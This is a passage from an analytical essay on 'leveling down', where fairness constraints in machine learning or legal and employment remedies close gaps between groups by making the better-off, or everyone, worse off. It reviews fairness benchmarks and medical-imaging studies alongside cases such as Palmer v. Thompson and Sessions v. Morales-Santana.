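Baumann concludes that parity could make both groups worse off. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022), an earlier version of the argument, has "would likely" instead of "could". The stronger wording is justified if the hospital chooses the most accurate way to equalize the rates, because that changes decisions in both groups. A hospital that equalized them only by giving minority patients more of the drug would harm only the minority.

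Equalizing how much patients benefit from a treatment, instead of how many receive it, can still lead to leveling down, as a simulation by Wilms and Heitz shows. They gave a treatment a value of 1 for patients who had a disease and −1 for patients who didn't, and looked for the rules that narrowed the gap in average benefit with the least loss to the decision-maker. One of these rules treated everyone in the better-off group, including patients who were very unlikely to have the disease. The rules that narrowed the gap further treated the patients in that group who were least likely to have the disease, but not those who were most likely to have it. The measure of benefit was sensible, but the rules were chosen to narrow a gap, and treating the wrong patients did that by lowering the better-off group's average benefit.

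Tightening a fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off, even when everyone wants a positive decision. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied a classifier that scores each person by a weighted sum of attributes. They measured each group's welfare by the share of its members who received a positive decision. They proved that whenever the constraint affects the classifier but still allows some unfairness, it can be tightened by an amount that leaves neither group better off. In some cases, it can be tightened by an amount that leaves both worse off.

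The first of these results is the weaker one, because it can hold even when the tightening is too slight to change anyone's decision. The second is a clear case of harm to everyone. It can happen partly because the constraint, a common stand-in for demographic parity that is easier to optimize, only limits the difference between the groups' average scores. A classifier can bring those averages closer together while fewer people in each group score high enough for approval. Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the "fairer" classifier conflicts with the Pareto principle.

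### Whether equal error rates matter in themselves

Some researchers defend equal error rates on principle. Kuppler and colleagues (2021) see "no obvious reason" why some people should deserve or need a higher probability of prediction errors than others. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote this passage and reply that it ignores the harm done to the better-off group, for instance when a screening program misses more cancers in that group.

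Kuppler and colleagues are right that patients in the worse-served group have done nothing to deserve more missed cancers. The same is true of patients in the better-served group whose cancers the program misses after the hospital raises their threshold. Sharing errors equally would be natural if their number were fixed, but in cancer screening it isn't, and an extra error in one group doesn't spare anyone in the other. Their argument about what patients deserve supports reducing errors in the worse-served group, but not adding errors in the other.

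A defender can instead treat parity as a duty, as deontic egalitarians do. This view fits classifiers better than natural disasters because developers choose the thresholds, so patients who receive worse service can complain to them.

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen frames his objection so that it also applies to duties. He uses three medical cases to argue that nobody would have a moral reason to bring about parity by leveling down. In each case, a program distinguishes malignant tumors from benign ones, untreated malignant tumors are dangerous, and the treatment has very bad side effects.

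- **Equal rates of positive diagnosis.** Half the tumors in the majority group are malignant, but only a fifth of those in the minority group. A perfect program has unequal rates, and the hospital could equalize them only by misdiagnosing people.
- **Equal accuracy.** The program is right 99% of the time for the majority and 95% for the minority, and nobody can improve the second figure. The hospital could equalize accuracy only by misdiagnosing more majority patients.
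- **Equal types of error.** The program is equally accurate for both groups, but more of its mistakes are false alarms in the majority and missed tumors in the minority. Missed tumors kill majority patients but not minority patients. The hospital could equalize the mix by replacing some of the majority's false alarms with missed tumors, which would kill people and help no one.

Deontic egalitarians usually hold that there is a duty to close gaps only when the worse-off benefit, and this restriction deals with all three cases. But a strict parity target doesn't include it, and the optimizer won't apply a restriction that the developers intended but didn't encode. The deontic view may explain why unequal service is unfair, but it doesn't justify the targets that developers enforce.

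Thomsen argues that telic egalitarians such as Temkin, who see some good in leveling down, are no better allies of parity, because they care about how people's whole lives go, and error rates are a poor guide to that. Suppose a program is more accurate for a group that is poorer and sicker than the rest of the population. Reducing its accuracy for that group would satisfy a parity target but make people's lives more unequal. Parity targets don't distinguish this from reducing accuracy for a privileged group, so even a committed egalitarian has reason to dislike them.

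Thomsen thinks that unintentional differences in how a program treats groups are bad because of the harm they cause. On this view, if better training could raise accuracy for the minority without making the majority worse off, failing to do it harms people. If nothing could raise it, the gap alone is not a harm of this kind. The hardest case for him is a program that can only redistribute a fixed amount of harm. A university with 100 places will reject the same number of applicants however it ranks them, so a ranking that gives most of the rejections to a minority doesn't seem to add any harm, yet many people would call it discriminatory.

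Thomsen replies that the same rejection often does more damage to people who are already disadvantaged, and that unequal treatment can cause further harm through stigma, resentment and loss of trust. These harms give developers a reason to reduce a gap even if accuracy falls, as long as the lost accuracy does no more harm than the gap did. So his account allows developers to lower the better-off group's results only if there is evidence that someone benefits. His reply may not cover a minority whose members are no more vulnerable than anyone else and who never learn how the ranking works. People who still think such a ranking is unfair need a reason other than harm.

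The harm-based account handles missed cancers better than parity does because it counts each one as a loss, whichever group the patient belongs to. It is also harder to apply, because estimating harm requires knowing how each kind of error affects different people, and Thomsen expects that developers will often lack this information. A gap can be calculated from the program's results alone, so gaps remain useful as warnings. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not object to measuring gaps for that purpose, only to using them to choose models.

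Mittelstadt and colleagues also suggest a tactical use for leveling down. A developer could deliberately lower a program's performance for the better-off group so that nobody can profit from a version that serves only that group well. If that group includes most of the paying customers, the company has a strong incentive to fix the program for everyone. This could justify a temporary loss if it led to better service for the worse-off group, but the program would serve patients less well in the meantime. Mittelstadt and colleagues believe that most leveling down in machine learning is unintentional and goes unnoticed, so it wouldn't pressure companies to improve their programs.

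## Deep networks that become fairer by getting worse for every group

A parity target could change the lender's classifier because the two groups' rates differed on its training data. With a large neural network, the groups' error rates on the training data often barely differ, because both are close to zero. Such a network has millions of adjustable numbers, enough to memorize every training label, even if the labels are random. A requirement that error rates be equal on the training data then has nothing to correct. Yet developers who add one often find that the gap on new data shrinks. In 2022, Zietlow and colleagues showed that in image classification the gap often shrinks because the network gets worse for both groups.

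### A gap that appears only on new data

Their explanation starts from a standard way of splitting a classifier's expected error into three parts. Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because identical inputs can have different labels. Bias (B) is the error in the predictions that a training method typically arrives at. Variance (V) is the extra error that comes from learning from one particular sample of data and not another. Leaving out some constants, the gap between groups 1 and 2 is

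gap = |(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

In a simple model, noise and bias are much larger than variance, and both show up as mistakes on the training data. Equalizing the groups' training errors therefore roughly equalizes their errors on new data. Image datasets usually record only one label per image, so there is no disagreement to count as noise. A large network also fits those labels so closely that Zietlow and colleagues treat its bias as zero. What remains is

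gap ≈ |V₁ − V₂|

Suppose the hospital's program is a network of this kind. It finds every cancer in both groups' training scans, so it already meets the parity target. On new scans, it finds 90 of every 100 cancers in one group and 70 in the other. A better network would find 90 and 80 on new scans, but it also finds every cancer in the training scans, so the constraint does not steer the optimizer toward it.

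Treating bias as zero is a simplification, because a network can fit its training images perfectly and still make the same mistake on new ones, no matter which sample it was trained on. But the practical conclusion still holds, because the remaining errors occur on images that weren't used to compute the constraint. The argument doesn't cover demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier can violate.

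The gap on new data can still shrink, because a classifier that guesses at random satisfies equalized odds, and so does one that always gives the same answer. Any general damage that moves a network towards guessing therefore counts as an improvement in fairness. If the hospital replaced the program's answer with a coin flip for half of all scans, it would find 70 in 100 cancers in the higher group and 60 in the lower. The gap would fall from 20 points to 10, because the higher group's detection rate was further above chance and would drop twice as much.

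Zietlow and colleagues suggest that a fairness penalty may unintentionally disturb training much as adding coin flips would, and that unsuitable synthetic images or stopping the training early could do the same. They did not isolate the cause.

### Seven methods tested on photographs of faces

They tested the idea on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Their networks detected 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses, gray hair or a smile, and they compared people whom the dataset labels male with everyone else. The table gives average percentages over the 13 attributes before and after each method. The starting figures differ because each method is compared with its own ordinary network.

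| Method | Accuracy, worse-served group | Recall, higher group | Recall, lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 89.52 → 89.06 | 72.29 → 67.41 | 57.09 → 59.74 |
| Domain-discriminative training | 89.52 → 89.39 | 72.29 → 70.13 | 57.09 → 55.06 |
| Domain-independent training | 89.52 → 88.93 | 72.29 → 75.61 | 57.09 → 66.05 |
| Adversarial training | 89.52 → 88.08 | 72.29 → 59.59 | 57.09 → 40.72 |
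| Balancing with synthetic images | 90.14 → 89.85 | 73.88 → 70.36 | 61.34 → 61.25 |
| Penalty on the recall gap | 90.14 → 87.86 | 73.88 → 56.11 | 61.34 → 52.34 |
| FairMixup | 91.44 → 86.36 | 80.89 → 47.85 | 72.92 → 44.27 |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE (their own) | 90.14 → 90.36 | 73.88 → 74.06 | 61.34 → 59.78 |

All seven existing methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group. Six also lowered it for the better-served group, while domain-discriminative training left it level.

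The penalty on the recall gap adds to the loss the squared difference between the two groups' average scores on photographs that show the attribute. It cut the gap from 12.54 points to 3.77, but the network also missed about 18 more of every 100 true cases in the group with higher recall and 9 more in the other, much as it did with the coin flips. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, which suggests that the network was mostly just answering "no" more often, since that answer is usually right for rare attributes.

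Zietlow and colleagues slightly overstate the pattern when they describe it as worse performance for every group. Reweighting raised recall for one group and lowered it for the other. Domain-independent training, which gives each group its own final classifier, raised recall for both groups but lowered accuracy by increasing false alarms.

Their own method, adaptive g-SMOTE, uses an image generator to blend a photograph with several similar ones that share its label. During training, the method repeatedly checks on held-out photographs which group the network serves worst, and adds synthetic images from that group. It was the only kind of method that raised the worse-served group's accuracy, though by just a fifth of a point. It also widened the recall gap to 14.28 points, so a developer who judged by that gap would have chosen the penalty instead.

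The benefit was larger when they divided people into four groups, by sex and by whether the attribute was present. With 160,000 training images and 32 attributes, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.74% to 68.06%, but accuracy elsewhere fell, which lowered overall accuracy from 87.37% to 85.77%. Adding synthetic images without targeting the worst group raised its accuracy only to 61.84%.

### Thirteen methods against a well-tuned baseline

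These results leave open whether the methods were harmful or just badly tuned. An ordinary network can look better or worse than a fairness method depending on how carefully each was tuned. Tan and colleagues addressed this in 2026 with the benchmark NH-Fair, which covers 13 methods and seven datasets. Four datasets contain photographs of people, two contain skin images and one contains images of birds.

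They searched for the best settings for every method on every dataset, which took more than 10,000 hours of processor time. As a baseline, they chose the ordinary network whose results came closest to the best any ordinary network had achieved for each group. For each fairness method, they first looked for a model that helped both groups, then, if there was none, for a compromise, and failing that, for the least harmful model. This procedure favors the fairness methods.

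They made these choices on one set of held-out images and then checked them on another. The table counts the datasets on which each outcome occurred in the final check, for five of the methods and for all 13 together.

| Method | Both groups gain | Worse-off gains, better-off loses | Both groups lose | Better-off gains, worse-off loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
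| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| FIS | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| All 13 methods | 29 | 9 | 39 | 13 |

(The last row adds up to 90 because one method could not handle one dataset.) Both groups did worse in 43% of cases, the most common outcome even after careful tuning. The compromise people usually mean by trading accuracy for fairness was the least common.

GapReg directly penalizes differences between groups. On Facet, where the network had to decide whether a person's face was visible, it brought the groups closer to both demographic parity and equalized odds. But accuracy improved for neither sex. It fell from 64.25% to 62.22% for the worse-served sex, and the accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 4.31 to 6.26 percentage points.

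RandAugment alters training images at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colors, to give the network more variety to learn from. It wasn't designed for fairness and uses no information about groups, but it should help if the gap on new data comes from variance. Tan and colleagues class it as helping both groups on all seven datasets, although on one set of skin images the worse-served group's result was unchanged to two decimal places.

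They also credit RandAugment with consistent gains in parity, but their average figures show a slightly wider accuracy gap on five of the seven datasets. On FairFace, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose from 66.34% to 67.69%, while the gap grew from 0.87 points to 1.44. Ranking the methods by accuracy gap alone would therefore penalize RandAugment for this result.

The same thing happened with models of different sizes. Averaged over five datasets, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a model that takes images and text, scored 70.51% for the worse-served group, compared with 69.32% for the 11-billion-parameter version. But the gap between groups was wider in the larger model, at 11.09 points compared with 10.08.

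The counts of outcomes don't show how large the losses were, and many were small. On CelebA, the worse-served group lost about 0.6 points under GapReg and the better-served group lost about 1.5. The outcomes were also unstable: GapReg had the same outcome on both sets of held-out images for only two of the seven datasets. So the benchmark gives good evidence that fairness methods often fail to beat a carefully trained network, but weaker evidence about any one method on any one dataset.

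It also casts doubt on older comparisons. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy and the gap both depended on the training algorithm and on whether the network had been pretrained on other images. The best algorithm differed between datasets. A study that uses the same settings throughout can therefore make a method look harmful when it only needed different settings, or helpful because it was compared with a poor baseline.

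### Chest X-rays and other medical images

In medicine, a program that performs worse can miss a disease. Many medical studies report the AUC, the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues trained networks to recognize X-rays with no sign of disease. They then added three kinds of penalty for violating equalized odds and gradually raised the penalty weight. At high weights, the gaps between ethnic groups disappeared, but no group gained. Whenever recall rose, the networks correctly identified a smaller share of negative cases. AUC dropped sharply, and the predicted probabilities became less reliable.

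Methods designed to help the worst-served group directly did no better than a baseline network trained on data in which every group appeared equally often.

Zhang and colleagues also found errors in the labels, which a program had produced by reading radiologists' reports. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program had marked as showing no disease, the program was right only 64.1% of the time. It was least accurate for the oldest patients, the group for which the networks also performed worst. The assumption that image data contain no noise is therefore only a convention of treating each image's one recorded label as the truth. A network can fit such labels perfectly and still learn more mistakes about older patients, and equalizing its measured error rates would not correct them.

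Another approach tries to remove information about the group from the network's internal description of an image. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved that this cannot be both effective and harmless if new patients resemble those in the training data. An ideally trained ordinary network uses group information only if it helps to predict the disease, so otherwise there is nothing to remove. When the information does help, it also helps with new patients of the same kind, so removing it makes predictions worse.

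Jones and colleagues then carried out 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, covering 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic. In all 11, when the test data matched the training data, removing group information lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups. The losses were largest where the group was hardest to detect from the image. The researchers suggest that in those cases, the features that reveal the group are entangled with those that reveal the disease.

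The proof does not apply when the training data contain a bias that is absent from the data the network is later used on. To test this case, Jones and colleagues damaged one group's training data by dropping examples, corrupting images or changing labels, then tested the networks on undamaged data. When the group was easy to detect, removing group information helped the disadvantaged group and left the other group's results roughly unchanged. The gains were clearest when the images had been corrupted. When the group was hard to detect, both groups did much worse. A hospital that knows how its archive is biased may therefore have a reason to remove group information, but it would need to know more about the bias than most hospitals do.

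Measuring only the spread of performance across groups can miss differences in how well the worst-served group does. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six approaches on another chest X-ray collection. Some of them edit the X-ray to hide the patient's age and sex. The spread of AUC across subgroups did not differ significantly between the six approaches, but the AUC of the worst-served subgroup did, and it was lowest for one of the image-editing approaches.

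Some recent methods have reduced gaps between groups with little loss in overall performance. In *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) find the group whose sick patients receive the lowest average scores and the group whose healthy patients receive the highest. They penalize the model when those sick patients score below healthy ones, or when those healthy patients score above sick ones. Training can reduce this penalty by separating the sick from the healthy more clearly, but not by making another group's results worse.

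On 82,282 chest X-rays, the measure of disparity, averaged over age, race and sex, fell from about 0.25 to 0.127, while AUC fell by 0.007. On 3,300 retinal images, disparity fell from 0.354 to 0.226, while AUC fell by 0.006. Two rival methods lost 0.061 AUC on the retinal images, but no rival lost more than 0.022 on the larger X-ray collection. This fits the variance explanation, since variance usually falls as the training set grows, but two datasets are too few to test it well.

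Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, trained 960 networks on skin and retinal images. They point out that a network can have equal average scores across groups while relying on different features for each group, because the differences cancel out. Adding a penalty for these differences in feature use gave better combinations of accuracy and equalized odds than penalizing differences in scores alone. Every type of penalty also did better than ordinary training.

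The comparison with ordinary training is less impressive than it sounds. Özbulak and colleagues scored each method by the best trade-offs among all its settings, so trying more settings can raise a method's score but never lower it. They tried five settings for each single penalty and 25 for each combination, while the total of 960 networks implies only one setting for ordinary training. They also used the test results to select networks that had small gaps and were at most about a point less accurate than the best ordinary network. This shows that such networks exist, but a developer would have to find them without seeing the test results.

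Both 2026 studies report performance for all patients together. A drop of 0.006 in overall AUC makes widespread harm unlikely, but performance could still have fallen more for a small group.

### A bad objective or failed learning

A network can end up worse for every group because the training objective rewards the harm, or because training failed to find a better network that scores higher on the objective. To tell which, a developer can compare the harmful model's score on that objective with the score of a model that is better for every group. If the harmful model scores higher, the objective is at fault, and if it scores lower, training failed.

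A fairness penalty can move models away from the best attainable results even when they aren't deep networks, as Tanji and colleagues found in an experiment on US employment records. Their classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. It is far too simple to memorize its data, and standard methods train it reliably, so the objective is more likely to be the cause than failed training. Ordinary training minimizes a sum of the groups' losses, weighted by group size. Tanji and colleagues restate a known result that no other model can Pareto-dominate one that minimizes such a sum. When they added a penalty for treating similar people differently, the objective was no longer a sum of that kind, so the guarantee no longer held.

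GroupDRO's results suggest that learning failed. The method repeatedly gives more weight to whichever group has the highest training loss, so its objective never improves when the worst-off group does worse. Yet on five of the seven NH-Fair datasets, both groups did worse than under the baseline. The objective could have caused the better-off group's decline, which it doesn't penalize, but not the worse-off group's. If the network has nearly memorized the training data, every group's training loss is close to zero, and reweighting the groups gives the network little new to learn.

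When a deep network trained with a gap penalty gets worse for every group, it is harder to tell whether the objective or the training process is responsible. A network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no loss and no gap in errors, so it scores best however large the penalty weight is. If raising the weight produces a network that makes more mistakes in every group, training has missed a solution that scores better on the objective. But developers often stop training before the fit is perfect, as Zhang and colleagues did. The penalty isn't zero at that point, and a worse network may score better on the objective.

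Minimizing the gap can also do harm after training, when developers choose which network to keep. Suppose the hospital's engineers train 50 networks with different settings, and several happen to be worse for both groups. If the engineers choose the network with the smallest gap on new scans, they may well pick one of those, even if no training run rewarded harm. Reporting the worst-served group's accuracy, as Zietlow and colleagues recommend, would expose the mistake.

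Computing the parity target on held-out data solves the problem of a constraint that is already satisfied, but it leaves the flaw in the objective. The hospital's gap is visible on held-out scans, so an optimizer with a penalty weight of 6 will again prefer 70 and 70 to 90 and 80.

Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, trained 21 small classifiers on top of one shared network. They adjusted each classifier using a different set of images that it had not been trained on, then combined the classifiers' predictions by vote. They could require every group's recall to reach a minimum instead of requiring equal recall across groups.

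They measured the best accuracy they could achieve at each floor from 50% to 100% and averaged the results. On a set of skin images where the smallest group had only 60 positive cases, their method scored 67.7%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary training. On a second set of skin images, it scored 71.1%, compared with 65.7%. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the floor from the effect of the voting, but on the first set, voting without the fairness adjustment scored only 57.0%.

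If variance causes the gap, the most direct response is to collect more data from the group on which the network performs worst. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* describes a way to plan this for chest X-rays. The method uses a sample of 1,024 images, half from Black patients and half from white patients, to decide whether to collect further images equally from both groups or mainly from one.

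## How courts, governments and employers close gaps by withdrawing benefits

A city, legislature or employer is also an optimizer when a law or court order requires it to treat two groups equally. It looks for a way to comply that interferes as little as possible with its other aims. Often it can stop providing the service to anyone, an option the hospital's engineers did not consider.

### The swimming pools of Jackson

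In 1962, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, ran four swimming pools for white residents and one for Black residents. Three Black residents won a court judgment against this segregation. The city then opened its parks, auditoriums, golf courses and zoo to everyone, but it closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth. The YMCA, which owned the fifth pool, kept running it for white people only.

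Black residents sued again to make the city reopen the pools. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the city. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the Constitution doesn't require cities to run pools, and that Jackson had closed its pools to Black and white residents alike. The city said integrated pools would be unsafe and lose money. Justice Black acknowledged some evidence that the real reason was opposition to integration, but he thought courts could rarely tell which of several motives had decided a vote. If a court struck down a measure for its motive, he added, the city could pass it again for a better reason.

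Both groups lost public pools, much as both groups lose under option E on the hospital's menu. This made access to public pools equal, but access to swimming was still unequal because white residents could swim at the YMCA's pool. A mostly Black college had acquired another of the pools for its students and their guests.

Eisenberg (1986), in *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)*, notes that cases in 1976 and 1977 undermined the Court's view in *Palmer* that motive is irrelevant. Huq (2022), in *The Discrete Charm of Leveling Down*, finds it implausible that Jackson had no discriminatory purpose. But he doesn't think the Constitution should forbid cities to level down in general, because a city that could never close a service couldn't move money from, say, swimming pools to libraries. Chief Justice Warren Burger worried in 1971 that such a rule would discourage cities from opening new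 facilities.

### Equal pensions and equal citizenship

Until 1977, the US Social Security system paid benefits to the wives and widows of insured workers automatically, but husbands and widowers had to prove that their wives had provided half their support. The Supreme Court struck down this condition and Congress repealed it, which leveled men up. To limit the cost, Congress then deducted recipients' government pensions from these benefits. For five years, it exempted people from the deduction if they would have qualified for benefits under the old rules, so men, but not women, had to prove dependency to be exempt. Congress also provided that if a court found the exemption unconstitutional, nobody would get it.

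Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, qualified for a benefit of $153.30 a month, but his $573 pension canceled all of it. A woman in his position would have been exempt from this reduction and kept the money. If he sued and won, he would still get nothing, and women would lose their exemption. A lower court called this arrangement an "adroit attempt" to discourage lawsuits.

In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Mathews could sue anyway, because he was claiming a right to equal treatment and not to a particular sum. It reasoned that discrimination can harm people by marking them as inferior, whether or not it costs them money, and that a court can satisfy the right to equal treatment by withdrawing the benefit from those who have it. The Court then upheld the exemption because it protected people who had planned their retirement around the old rules, so the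 women kept their money.

That principle decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017). Luis Ramón Morales-Santana, born in the Dominican Republic to an unmarried American father and a Dominican mother, was facing deportation. An unmarried American mother could pass citizenship to a child born abroad if she had lived in the United States for one year. When Morales-Santana was born, an unmarried father needed ten years, at least five of them after the age of 14, and his father had left Puerto Rico 20 days too early to meet the five-year requirement.

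Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the Court, found that the law relied on an outdated belief that unmarried fathers have little to do with their children. The Court held the difference unconstitutional and then had to choose a remedy. Congress had since reduced the ten years to five, so these were the main possibilities for future children, in years of residence required of the American parent:

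| Rule | Unmarried mother | Unmarried father | Married parent with a foreign spouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Extend the exception to unmarried fathers | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Extend the exception to everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Withdraw the exception | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Court withdrew the exception, so unmarried mothers now need four more years and nobody else needs fewer. For families, even the previous law Pareto-dominates this result. Morales-Santana won his equality argument but did not become a citizen.

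The Court chose the remedy it thought Congress would have wanted. It said that extending a benefit is usually the right remedy, and it had done this in earlier cases where a law denied a small group something most people had. In this case, the longer requirement was the general rule, and the exception favored a small group. Extending the exception only to unmarried fathers would have treated married couples' children worse than other children, which the Court did not believe Congress would have wanted. Extending it to everyone would have made the shorter requirement the general rule.

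In effect, the Court looked for the equal rule closest to Congress's plan. It weighed a family's loss of citizenship only to the extent that Congress would have cared about it. This explains how judges sympathetic to equality could choose an option that helped no family.

In *Leveling Down Gender Equality*, Thomas (2020) argues that courts should start from a strong presumption in favor of extending a benefit rather than withdrawing it. They could depart from this only where extending the benefit would place an undue burden on the defendant or third parties. She relies on the constitutional right to a meaningful remedy, which Morales-Santana did not get. Her rule would protect people who bring successful claims, but it would require judges to spend public money or rewrite general rules more often. Huq warns that legislatures might respond by creating fewer exceptions, even helpful ones.

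Huq suggests another option: give the successful claimant the benefit and apply the stricter rule to everyone else in the future. The Court found that Morales-Santana had been wronged but left him with nothing. Under Huq's approach, he would have become a citizen, and nobody would have been worse off than under the Court's ruling. The Court has rejected remedies of this kind in other cases, where people harmed at the same time as the claimant would have received nothing. Huq replies that there is a good reason to single out the claimant, who was subject to an invalid rule and successfully challenged it.

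American courts don't always accept leveling down. Montana excluded religious schools from a scholarship program for private schools, and its supreme court resolved the dispute by ending the whole program. The US Supreme Court rejected that solution in 2020. Huq finds it hard to explain the Court's pattern of remedies without referring to the justices' policy preferences.

### Detention powers in Britain

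A 2001 British law let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects, but not British ones, without trial. In *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, declared this power incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights because it was disproportionate and discriminated by nationality or immigration status (LCCSA, 2004).

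The government could have ended the discrimination by detaining British suspects too, but the detention power would still have been disproportionate. It could also have given up special powers over all suspects, British or foreign. Instead, Parliament replaced detention in 2005 with control orders, which let a minister impose curfews and other restrictions on both groups.

The new order imposed a 12-hour curfew on Mahmoud Abu Rideh, a foreign suspect detained in December 2001, and limited his visitors and meetings, according to a judgment published by The National Archives. A report republished by LCCSA (2006) described a 22-year-old British citizen from Yorkshire who was under an order by April 2006, when a High Court judge found that the system denied suspects a fair hearing. The UK government counted 38 people who had been under an order by December 2008, when 15 orders were in force.

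This resembles option C, in which one group gains and the other loses. Foreign suspects exchanged detention for a curfew, while British suspects faced new restrictions. Foreign suspects would have gained just as much if the government had left British suspects alone. But the government said it needed the powers because the threat was real. If restricting British suspects prevented attacks, the public gained, and equality was not the only reason for the restrictions.

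### The message that a withdrawal sends

Brake (2004) argues in *When equality leaves everyone worse off* that leveling down can repeat the insult of the original discrimination. Elisa Cazares ranked first in her class at a high school on the Tohono O'odham reservation in Arizona, but the school refused to admit her to the National Honor Society because she was pregnant, unmarried and not living with the child's father. A court found sex discrimination and ordered the school to include her in the induction ceremony. The school canceled the ceremony and left the society.

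No student was now a member, so the school had removed the difference in treatment. But it had shown that it would rather honor nobody than honor Cazares, and it had given the other students a reason to blame her. Brake thinks this may have been more humiliating than the original exclusion.

Justice Byron White made a similar argument in his dissent about Jackson's pools, writing that closing them expressed an official view that Black people were unfit to associate with white people. Justice William Douglas, also dissenting, quoted appeals judges who said the closings had taught Black residents that "the price of protest is high". People who complain about a segregated library might lose the library. Brake calls this a double bind, because victims must either put up with discrimination or risk making things worse for others.

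The same risk arises in other cases. Brake reports that Brown University proposed to correct inequality in college sports by cutting places for men, and that several school districts banned all student clubs, or threatened to, after complaints of discrimination against gay and lesbian groups.

Brake proposes asking what a withdrawal expresses in its social setting and whether it shows equal concern for everyone affected. This test explains why identical treatment can still be discriminatory, and it distinguishes Jackson's pool closures from the remedy in *Morales-Santana*. Jackson closed its pools to avoid mixing Black and white swimmers, so the closure continued the thinking behind segregation. Ginsburg's remedy withdrew an advantage that relied on a stereotype about parents, without suggesting that fathers were unworthy of it.

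However, the test depends on disputable judgments. Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted with the majority, saw no message of inferiority in the pool closings because Jackson had integrated its other facilities and its pools had been losing money. He gave too little weight to the timing, since the city closed the pools only after losing in court. But a city with a real budget crisis might also close a pool soon after a lawsuit, so a judge would need evidence beyond the timing to distinguish the two cases.

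### Pay and public services

Employers can close pay gaps by paying the better-paid group less. Thomas describes how the BBC reduced some men's pay in 2018 after investigations showed that it paid its female editors substantially less than their male counterparts. The US Equal Pay Act forbids employers to comply by cutting pay. An older American law, the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gave citizens of every race the same legal protection "as is enjoyed by white citizens", so taking that protection away from white citizens would not have met its standard.

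An employer barred from cutting pay may still be able to narrow a gap by giving men smaller raises. A 2006 Danish law required firms with at least 35 employees to report pay separately for men and women. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, compared firms just above that size with smaller ones, before and after the law. The gap in the larger firms fell by about 2 percentage points, or 13%, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Total wage costs in those firms fell, but so did productivity, and profits did not change.

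Men whose pay grew more slowly still earned more than the year before, but less than they would have without the law, and the second comparison is the right one for judging the law's effect. By that standard, most of the narrowing was leveling down, because it came from smaller raises for men and not from extra money for women. Women may still have benefited in ways the gap doesn't measure, such as having better information when they negotiated.

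Results elsewhere vary. Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, also found that a British disclosure law narrowed the gap by slowing men's pay growth. Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2023), in *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?*, found no clear effect in Austria, where firms share their reports with staff but don't publish them. An EU directive adopted in 2023 gave member states until June 2026 to introduce pay transparency rules. It requires larger employers to review pay with workers' representatives if any category of workers has an unexplained gap of at least 5% that the employer doesn't correct within six months. An employer could get below 5% by raising women's pay or holding back men's.

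Public services can disappear for similar reasons. In 2016, the US Department of Justice found that many of the free lecture recordings published by the University of California, Berkeley, were inaccessible to people with disabilities, partly because they lacked accurate captions. In 2017, the university removed more than 20,000 recordings from public view, citing the high cost of captioning them as one reason. People who could use the recordings lost access to them, and deaf viewers gained nothing. In a 2022 settlement, the university agreed to make most of its existing online content, and all of its future content, accessible.

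### When withdrawing a benefit can be defended

Some advantages, like a nobleman's title, are valuable only because other people lack them. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, gives the example of the opera singer Maria Callas, who demanded that every opera house pay her one dollar more than its next-highest-paid singer. Taking away the extra dollar would raise her rivals' standing even if none of them received the money. Huq cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that people have no valid complaint about losing a feeling of superiority.

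Part of the value of a good school is the advantage it gives its students over others in competing for jobs and college places. Huq argues that wealthy, mostly white American communities hoard this advantage by limiting affordable housing and tying school places to home addresses. He cites a finding that mostly nonwhite school districts received $23 billion less in 2016 than mostly white districts with the same number of students. He proposes that courts break the link between addresses and schools and make districts share students and money, even if the best schools get worse.

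Much of this would be redistribution, because the children who now have least would gain. The argument is weaker if officials only make good schools worse. Children at those schools would have less of an advantage in the job market, but they would also learn less, and other people would lose the benefit of what they might have learned. Freiman describes a related argument in *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, that the worse-off would gain more if the law stopped parents from buying unequal private education. Whether this is true depends on how much of education's value comes from being ahead of others.

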